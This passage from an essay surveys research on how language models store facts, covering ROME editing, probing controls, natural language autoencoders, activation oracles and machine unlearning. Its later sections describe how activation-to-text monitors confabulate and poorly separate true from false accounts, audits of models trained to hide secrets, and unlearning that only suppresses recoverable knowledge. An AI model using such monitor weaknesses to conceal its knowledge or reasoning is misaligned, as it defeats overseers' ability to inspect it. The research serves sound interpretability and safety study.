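The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the damaged run to the restored run measures how much that state contributes. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward parts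 in the middle layers supply facts about a subject while the model processes the end of the subject's name.

Tracing deals with activations, so they needed another experiment to test the weights. They devised an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the value matrix W of one feed-forward part as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first averaged the activations for "Space Needle" over a set of short texts, which gave a key k\*. They then searched for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing it took the Space Needle to be. Finally, they changed the matrix so that k\* led to v\*:

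Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the new value minus the old one. C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this unusually simple form to help identify the edited layer.

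A popular version of the demonstration moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and a toy memory shows how the formula does it. Let the Eiffel Tower's key be (1, 0) and the Louvre's (0, 1), and let the values for Paris and Rome be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) sends both landmarks to Paris. With only these two keys, C has no effect. The gap between Rome and Paris is (−1, 1), so the edit is

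[1 1; 0 0] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 1; 1 0]

with a semicolon between rows. The new matrix sends the Eiffel Tower to Rome and leaves the Louvre in Paris. But suppose another Paris landmark has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the Eiffel Tower's. Its value was (1.4, 0), which points entirely to Paris, and the edit turns it into (0.8, 0.6), partly Rome. Taking this landmark into account in C would reduce the total disturbance but couldn't eliminate it, because keys of two numbers leave room for only two landmarks that don't interfere.

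Meng and colleagues tested edits on 7,500 false statements. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer a higher probability than the competing one. For similar subjects, the intended answer was the original one.

| | New fact | New fact, reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
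| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but damaged its answers about similar subjects, while ROME mostly left those answers unchanged. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

ROME seems to change one fact more or less by itself, which Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely, yet the change is spread across millions of weights. The matrix it edits in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 × 6,400 entries, about 10 million weights, and a rank-one change generally shifts nearly all of them a little. The whole change can still be described with 8,000 numbers, a column of 1,600 and a row of 6,400.

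### Where the fact is and where the edit works

ROME shows that a feed-forward part can hold a new fact, but not that the old fact was stored there. If it was, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. They traced each fact and then edited it at a range of layers.

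Tracing barely predicted which edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME nearly always worked. Its average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other tasks, such as making the true answer less likely. Tracing did best on an artificial task they had designed to resemble tracing, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

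Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing identify different things. Tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the activations, while editing finds where changing the weights can alter the answer. An edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about the middle layers.

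A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the original fact was stored, or whether it was stored in any one place. It is better evidence that people can change the model's answers selectively, which matters most to a developer correcting a birthday. Someone who wants the old birthday removed from the weights needs further evidence, because an overridden fact may still be there.

### A fact or an association between wordings

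In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to identify Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Across some 5,000 edits, the methods they tried, including ROME, often failed to change related facts consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

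The prompt's success means that the models could often draw the inference once they were given the fact, so the edit must have put the fact into the weights in a form less useful for reasoning. This may be better evidence about editing than about how ordinary training stores facts. People don't draw every inference either. Ramsey and colleagues point out that, on the everyday view, someone can believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and keep searching the bedroom.

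Even when models learn a fact by ordinary training, they can fail to recall it in reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then couldn't say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

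The invented statements rule out the obvious alternative explanation for the celebrity result, that the web has far more pages about Tom Cruise than about his mother. The cause is probably that when the title follows the composer's name in training, the update makes the title more probable after the name but doesn't directly make the name more probable after the title. In terms of keys and values, only the name has become a key. Meng and colleagues noticed the same thing about ROME, where "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and its reverse need separate edits.

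Philosophers had an older version of this worry. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people can train a network to recognise only one of them. The reversal result is more awkward in one respect, because the two sentences about *Abyssal Melodies* state the same fact, whereas either sentence about John and Mary could be true without the other.

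A one-way link from a subject to an attribute describes the results better than either a fact or an association between wordings. "Wordings" is too narrow for the edits, since ROME's changes survived rephrasing 96.4% of the time. "Fact" seems too strong if it means something that a person can recall from either the subject or the attribute. By the extraction criterion, the model contains the information that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, because someone who gives it the composer's name can get the title. A tester who only gave the title and asked for the composer would wrongly conclude that the information wasn't there. Similarly, a model might provide a person's telephone number when given their name but fail to identify the person when given the number.

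### Invented biographies

The training text also affects how much a stored fact resembles a bare sequence of words. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied this in a series of papers called *Physics of Language Models*. Real facts are hard to test with because nobody knows how often, or in what words, they appeared in a model's training text. So Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, gave each a date and place of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work, and trained models on biographies that stated these details.

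In 2023, researchers trained models on biographies, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, always worded the same way, the models could recite the biographies but, even after fine-tuning, answered fewer than one in ten of the test questions correctly. When training included several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, they answered more than nine in ten correctly.

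The explanation seems to be that a fixed biography lets the model predict the employer from everything before it, including the birthday and the university, so a question that supplies only the name doesn't retrieve the employer. If the sentences keep changing order, the name is the only thing that reliably comes before the employer, and the model learns to connect the two. Allen-Zhu and Li found support for this in the activations, where the employer could be read at the person's name only after varied training.

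The single-biography model would pass the test of discoverable extraction, since it can complete the biography when given the start, but it would fail almost any test that consists of questions. Its weights contain the name of the person's employer only as part of a passage, so someone who tested it with questions alone could wrongly conclude that the information was absent. The result also helps explain why famous facts are easier to get out of a model than obscure ones, since the web repeats famous facts in many different words.

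In a 2024 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can hold about 2 bits of this knowledge per weight, somewhat below the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found for random strings. If there are 300 possible universities, recording which one a person attended takes about 8.2 bits, so each such fact takes up the capacity of roughly four weights, though it need not be stored in any particular four. When training repeated each fact often enough, even models with no feed-forward parts came close to 2 bits per weight, so the attention weights must have held the facts. Facts therefore don't have to be stored in the feed-forward parts, though language models may usually look them up there.

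### Taking the weights apart

Recent work tries to split up the weights themselves, without starting from a chosen fact. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sort directions in the weights by how much the loss depends on them. Near the end of training, moving the weights a small distance ε in direction d raises the loss by about

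½ε² · dᵀHd

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and dᵀHd is the curvature in that direction. Suppose that a certain small step raises the loss by 5 on one memorised passage in a million and has no effect on the others. The average rise is 0.000005. A step of the same size in a direction that all text relies on might raise the loss by only 0.01 on each passage, but the average is then 2,000 times higher. Directions that serve a single passage therefore look almost flat on average, while shared ones look steep.

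Merullo and colleagues removed the flattest parts of some weight matrices. The models then recited far less memorised text, including passages that the removal hadn't targeted. They also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text in the prompt. Factual recall, like recitation, seems to depend on parts of the weights that few inputs use. This is evidence against the view that every weight matters equally to everything. However, the method separates a whole class of contents from the rest, and it doesn't show that an individual fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, has its own direction.

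In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) try to split a network's weights into individual pieces. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each of the same form as a ROME edit, and train these pieces so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. During training, they shrink the supposedly unneeded pieces by random amounts and penalise any change in the output. The method recovered the expected parts of small artificial networks whose workings they already knew.

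If this decomposition succeeded for facts in a language model, it would be the hidden code that Ramsey and colleagues admitted would undermine their argument. A matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways, so the evidence would have to come from removing a piece. If the model then lost the Eiffel Tower's location, however the question was worded, and lost nothing else, the weights would have contained that fact separately, even if the piece contributed to every entry of the matrix. Other facts probably have no such piece. The 1990 network's answer about cats' legs came from what it had learned about other statements, so there may have been no piece that held that answer alone.

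## What a probe shows about what a model knows

A fact may not have its own set of weights, so searching for where it is stored can fail even when the model always gives the right answer. Probing doesn't require this search, because a probe uses the model's activations to predict, for example, whether a statement is true.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It takes the activations h at one position, often several thousand numbers, multiplies each by a weight of the probe's own, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

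p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training sets w and b so that p is high for statements labelled true and low for those labelled false. It does not change the language model's own weights. Suppose a model had only two activations and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −1. If "Paris is in France" produces the activations (2, 1), the sum is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and the probe gives the statement an 88% chance of being true. If "Paris is in Italy" produces (0, 1), the sum is −2 and the chance is 12%.

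If a probe like this gets 90% of new statements right, it is tempting to conclude that the model knows where Paris is. That conclusion needs three more premises:

- The activations supply the answer, and the probe has not simply learned it from the labels.
- The model itself uses whatever the probe reads.
- The information comes from the weights, not from the text that the researcher typed in.

A probe can be accurate even if one of these is false.

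### Whether the probe has done the learning

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word one of 45 tags at random, so that "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. They trained the same kinds of probe on these tags, which a probe can learn only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

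| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can learn an arbitrary list almost as well as it learns grammar, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify each word.

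A control has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control. The average difference for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.284, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

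*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe. Its own method scored 74% on them, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so it rises if the probe memorises a long list.

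For statements about cities, a simpler precaution is to test the probe on cities that were not in its training data. Learning from its labels that Paris goes with France would not help the probe classify statements about Lyon.

### What the activations add to the text

Another objection applies to every probe, however simple. The network computes its activations h from the text X by a fixed procedure, and a computation can lose information but can't create any. For any label Y, therefore,

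I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. It has an odd consequence for truth. Given the world as it is, the sentence "Lyon is in France" settles whether it is true, so in this sense the typed sentence already holds all the information about its own truth, and the activations can't hold more.

The inequality assumes an ideal reader, one who can work out anything that the text determines and so already knows geography. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, measure information for a limited reader instead. If V is the set of readers allowed, for example all linear classifiers, the usable information is

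I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about Y that the best reader in V has without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing X. Suppose half the statements in a set are true, so that the reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about each. A linear classifier that sees only codes for the letters would do little better than guess, so it would gain almost no information. If the same kind of classifier is given the activations instead, and is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence, its remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits per statement.

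Computation can increase usable information, as it does when someone decrypts a message. A linear probe can't tell true statements from false ones using the text, but it can using the activations the network computes from that text. This is also a good reason to keep probes simple, because if a probe could work out the answer from the text alone, its success would not be evidence of anything the network had done. Whether a property counts as present therefore depends on which probes a researcher allows, much as the share of *Harry Potter* that counts as memorised depends on a threshold.

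### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Information can be easy to read from the activations and play no part in what the model does next. To find out, researchers change the activations and watch the output. They can erase what a probe reads by removing the part of h that lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

In the two-number example, this turns (2, 1) into (0.8, 1.6) and (0, 1) into (0.4, 0.8). The probe now gives both statements about Paris the same 27% chance of being true. But the second number is still twice as large for the true statement, so a new probe could easily distinguish them. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore repeatedly trained a new probe and erased its direction, until linear probes could no longer detect the property. When they did this to the language model BERT, removing the properties that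 probes had detected most accurately did not reliably harm its predictions the most.

Researchers can also push the activations along a direction instead of erasing it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a direction that separated true statements from false ones, and by shifting activations along it they got a model to label false statements true. This is much better evidence that the model uses the direction than a probe's accuracy is, but it isn't conclusive. A strong push can produce activations that no real text would produce, and one direction may carry several properties at once. A successful change also doesn't show how the model normally arrives at its answer, which was also a limit of editing facts in the weights.

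### From activations to weights

Nguyen and colleagues' probes identified random bit strings that could only have come from the input, so a claim that the weights contain a fact has to rule out both the input and the probe's own training as the source. If the prompt is an article that mentions Lyon's location, a successful probe may only be picking up the location from the article. If the prompt is just "Lyon is in France", nothing in the prompt shows whether the sentence is true, and a probe trained on other cities can't supply the answer either. If the probe is right about hundreds of such cities, and right more often than the same probe applied to a network with random weights, the information must come from the trained weights.

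The Munich court used the same reasoning for song lyrics, but here the probe is one more possible source to exclude. This reasoning still doesn't show whether the weights store Lyon's location as a record or the model infers it from something else, such as the city's French-looking name. A tester could use cities with misleading names, for example by comparing Las Cruces, New Mexico, with towns in Spain.

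### Answers that a model has but does not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to find out whether models hold answers that they don't give. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

The value of K depends on how the researcher scores the answers. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether that answer is right. Internal scores can use the activations. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

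The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's activations for a question and a proposed answer together. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, and made sure these did not give away the test answers.

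One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, which is a bus, although BMW makes an engine called the B58. With two correct answers and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's results were:

| Score | Highest-ranked answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
| Probability of replying "True" | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

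The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best external score's, 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama 3 8B. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

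A tester who asked one of those questions 1,000 times would probably conclude that the model lacked the answer. The probe is good evidence against that conclusion. The experimenters supply the correct answer, but picking it out from among 200 wrong ones takes about 7.7 bits of information that neither the question nor the probe's training provides. However, the added answer comes from a database and the wrong ones come from the model, so the probe might be responding to a difference in form. If so, it should also favour the names of other people's spouses from the same database, which is easy to check.

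The probe detects something closer to recognising a name than to recalling it. Asking the model to judge an answer also worked better than relying on what it would generate, which explains why Llama's gap was small. Part of the hidden knowledge can therefore be obtained by asking the model a different question. The rest has limited practical value so far. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among them.

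### When a readable state counts as a belief

In everyday speech, someone who knows a thing also believes it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue against using probes to infer a model's beliefs. They tested two published methods for detecting truth in activations and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways, for example from plain statements to their negations. A probe that has learned which names go together, rather than which statements are true, will be right about "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" but wrong about "Paris is not in Italy".

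Training on negations too would remove that fault but not the underlying problem, which is that many other properties nearly always accompany truth, such as being widely believed or being likely to appear in an encyclopedia. A probe trained on ordinary facts could be detecting any of these. Testing which one it detects requires statements that have some of these properties but not others, such as popular misconceptions, which are widely believed but false. For the most interesting cases, nobody may have the right labels. Levinstein and Herrmann don't rule out that language models have beliefs. Keeping track of what is true might help a model predict text, and they leave open whether models do so.

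*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four conditions for calling an internal state a belief. The state should be accurate on matters where the model has had a chance to learn the truth. It should be coherent, so if it represents "Paris is in France" as 90% likely, it should represent the negation as about 10% likely. It should be uniform, meaning that the same way of reading it works for geography, medicine and sport. And the model should use it to produce its output.

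In the most striking cases that Gekhman and colleagues found, the probe ranks the right answer first but the model fails to produce it, so these cases do well on accuracy and badly on use. Their definition of knowledge also leaves out coherence with related facts, so a model could know by their measure that Paris is the capital of France without connecting this to Paris being in France. Their finding is best described as stored information that the model can't readily express. Calling it a belief would require evidence that it influences other things the model does.

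### Turning activations into text

A probe can only predict the labels it was trained on, so a researcher has to know in advance what to look for. Two newer kinds of tool produce sentences instead of predicting labels. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes activations without needing a specific question.

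An NLA consists of two language models, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The verbaliser V turns a list of activations h into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor R tries to recover h from those paragraphs alone. After a first stage in which both learn from summaries of text, training minimises the average of

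‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the verbaliser earns a reward for any wording that helps the reconstructor. Anthropic's NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker before the message had mentioned vodka, and well before the answer began. The descriptions led the researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

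The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the descriptions report. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and made matching edits throughout. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's activations. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't add any odd number to the descriptions, so it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely.

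However, the worry that the probe does the learning is stronger here. A linear probe on 4,000 activations has 4,001 adjustable numbers, whereas the verbaliser starts as a full copy of the model it describes and can fill gaps from its own knowledge. In one audit, the original model had been trained on fabricated documents about an Oxford study, and some of the NLA's descriptions named that study. Because the verbaliser began with the same weights, this is still evidence that the weights contained the information, but it is weaker evidence that the particular activations did.

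These tools may also get their answers from the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks used to test them, their descriptions add nothing to what a language model can get from the original text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that. A better test uses models fine-tuned on a secret word that never appears in the output. Bauer and colleagues' oracle named the word in 46.6% of cases. It was right 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten answers agreed, but that happened in fewer than a fifth of cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, got the best results on this kind of task by listing possible words and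 having the oracle score each one, which again is recognition, not recall. An oracle's failure is hard to interpret because a concept can be in the activations even if the oracle can't name it, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out.

### How accurate the descriptions are

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Another language model, which saw only the NLAs' descriptions, correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the original text, such as its topic, its tense and the people it named. Yet the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in the descriptions. For example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but one description gave it as Kristopher Ellis.

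The 75% figure probably overstates how often the descriptions are wrong about the model, because Lek and colleagues checked them against the text. The English message did not state that its writer was Russian, so the most useful claim in Anthropic's case would have counted as unsupported. But an invented surname is an error, and the training method does little to prevent such errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a sentence can be enough to reconstruct an activation and still describe it falsely. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes the same case, in which reconstruction depends on wording whose content is false. "Kristopher Ellis" might help the reconstructor because it is a man's full name.

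Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this weakness in one released NLA, using its reconstructor as the judge. The NLA's description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a fluent description that differed by one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from chance with 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. An NLA can therefore reliably indicate a passage's topic while being nearly useless for deciding between two specific accounts of the passage.

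Prediction is a harder test, since a person who understands why a model did something should be able to say what would have changed it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations and tested edits to the prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short program did in 26 of 30 attempts when the program's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An AI agent then had to predict which edits would change the behaviour. It was no more accurate with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the NLA's output causally linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Better reconstruction may not help much, because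 *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) finds that it doesn't necessarily improve predictions of what a model will do.

The same tools have helped in audits of models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide something. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. He wants them because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. His team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if its descriptions contain some invented details, as long as someone follows up each alarm by checking the transcript, the training data or the effect of changing the activations.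 But anyone using a description to say what a model knows has to make those checks first.

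## What it takes to remove something from weights

Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to find correct answers that a model never gave in 1,000 attempts. A developer who has promised to delete an answer therefore can't prove it is gone by showing that the model no longer gives it. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some information or ability. In practice, researchers use the term for both removal, where the information leaves the weights, and suppression, where the model stops displaying it but a little further training brings it back.

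### As if the data had never been there

The strictest standard is a comparison with a model that never trained on the data. Training is partly random because the starting weights and the order of examples vary, so retraining without certain documents could produce any of many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining would.

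Retraining from scratch meets this standard by definition, but for a large model it is usually too expensive. Developers can reduce the cost by planning for deletion before training. For example, if they train ten networks, each on a different part of the data, and average the predictions, they need to retrain only one network to meet a deletion request. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that such schemes don't help with a model like Llama 3, whose developers didn't train it that way.

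Approximate unlearning allows a small difference from retraining. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition, which has two numbers, ε and δ. For every set R of possible weights, it requires

Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

Pr[unlearned model is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in R] + δ

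No kind of result may be much more likely under one procedure than under the other. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is the small amount by which either probability may exceed that limit.

Let R be all the models that give Mia Müller's true date of birth when asked. Suppose that 1% of models retrained without her data would guess it, and that ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001. Then the chance that the unlearned model gives her date of birth must lie between about 0.8% and 1.2%. A procedure whose models never gave the right date would fail, because a model can avoid a date only if something in it depends on that date.

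This definition may be hard to meet. Developers would like to work from the weights and the deleted data, without going back to the rest of the training data, but *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that this is not always possible. Suppose a model stores only the highest salary in a company, and the best-paid employee asks for deletion. The model should now hold the second-highest salary, but neither the old weights nor the request contains that number. Developers could make the update if the model had also stored the next-highest salaries, but it would then have to memorise more than its task required.

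### When the data goes and the knowledge stays

These definitions concern the influence of particular documents. If a developer deletes one article about the Eiffel Tower and retrains, the new model will still place the tower in Paris, because that fact appears in thousands of other documents. Under the definition, an unlearned model must do the same. Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of deletion "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, judged against a model that never trained on any example of it.

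People who ask a company to delete their data usually want untraining. Safety researchers who want a model to lack a dangerous ability want the whole subject removed, and the relevant documents are hard to identify. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that people could get some basic French out of GPT-2 even though its training data consisted of English documents with an occasional French phrase. A removed fact can also be inferred from others that remain. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested several unlearning methods and found that supposedly removed facts were often easier to recover with questions that required several steps of reasoning than with direct questions.

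Untraining can also remove more than a developer wants. Suppose a model learned to write good condolences from a set of private letters. A model retrained without the letters would write worse condolences, so a properly untrained model must too. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", accepts this consequence. A method that deliberately keeps the skill may be useful, but in the paper's terms it would be suppression or editing.

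### Changing a trained model

Most methods for language models start from the finished weights. The simplest reverse the training update. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, so these methods raise it on the text to be forgotten while continuing to lower it on other text. In the version called gradient difference, the quantity to minimise is

L = −L(forget) + L(retain)

A gentler variant trains the model to give every token the same probability when it processes the unwanted text.

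Other methods change the activations instead. The best known is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which trains the model so that its activations move in a random direction on text about the unwanted subject and stay nearly the same on other text.

These unlearning methods need little data and often do well on the usual tests, which ask the model questions about the removed subject. But these tests can miss information that is still in the model, and so can probes. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) note that linear probes do poorly on models treated with RMU, although people have recovered the supposedly removed information from the same models by other means.

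### Teaching back some of the facts

Deeb and Roger wanted a test that would tell removal from suppression. They begin with a definition, using the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. If it had been 1949, and training and unlearning had otherwise gone the same way, would the final weights be predictably different? If so, the weights still carry information about the answer. In symbols, unlearning has removed the answer Y only if

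I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning procedure and I, as before, for shared information in bits.

Nobody can rerun history with a different founding date, so researchers devised a practical test. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and used an unlearning method to try to remove them all from a model. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest.

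The 628 facts used for this training contain almost no information about the 157 used for the test. Yet for facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, accuracy recovered to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same extra training. This was true of all three unlearning methods tested. As a control, a model was trained in the same way on some invented birthdays and tested on others it had never been taught. It got at most 31.2% right, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

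Training on some of the facts therefore can't have taught the model the others. It probably undid something general that unlearning had added, such as a tendency to answer this kind of question wrongly. Unlearning had suppressed the answers, which were still in the weights. In a harder version of the test, Deeb and Roger made a model hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and the test quickly brought it back to 83%.

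The 88% figure is a little high because some of the accuracy comes from guessing. If the untouched model scored 80% and the treated one 70.4%, the ratio would be 88%, but the treated model would have only about 83% of the untouched model's above-chance accuracy. Failing to recover facts with this test also doesn't show that they are gone from the weights. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the weights, revealing some might not reveal the rest. The test can't be used for a skill such as programming, since training on some exercises improves performance on others.

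Unlearning results also depend on how the model learned the fact. When Deeb and Roger added invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, two of the three unlearning methods left less than 35% recoverable. Tests on recently added facts may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is for facts from a model's original training.

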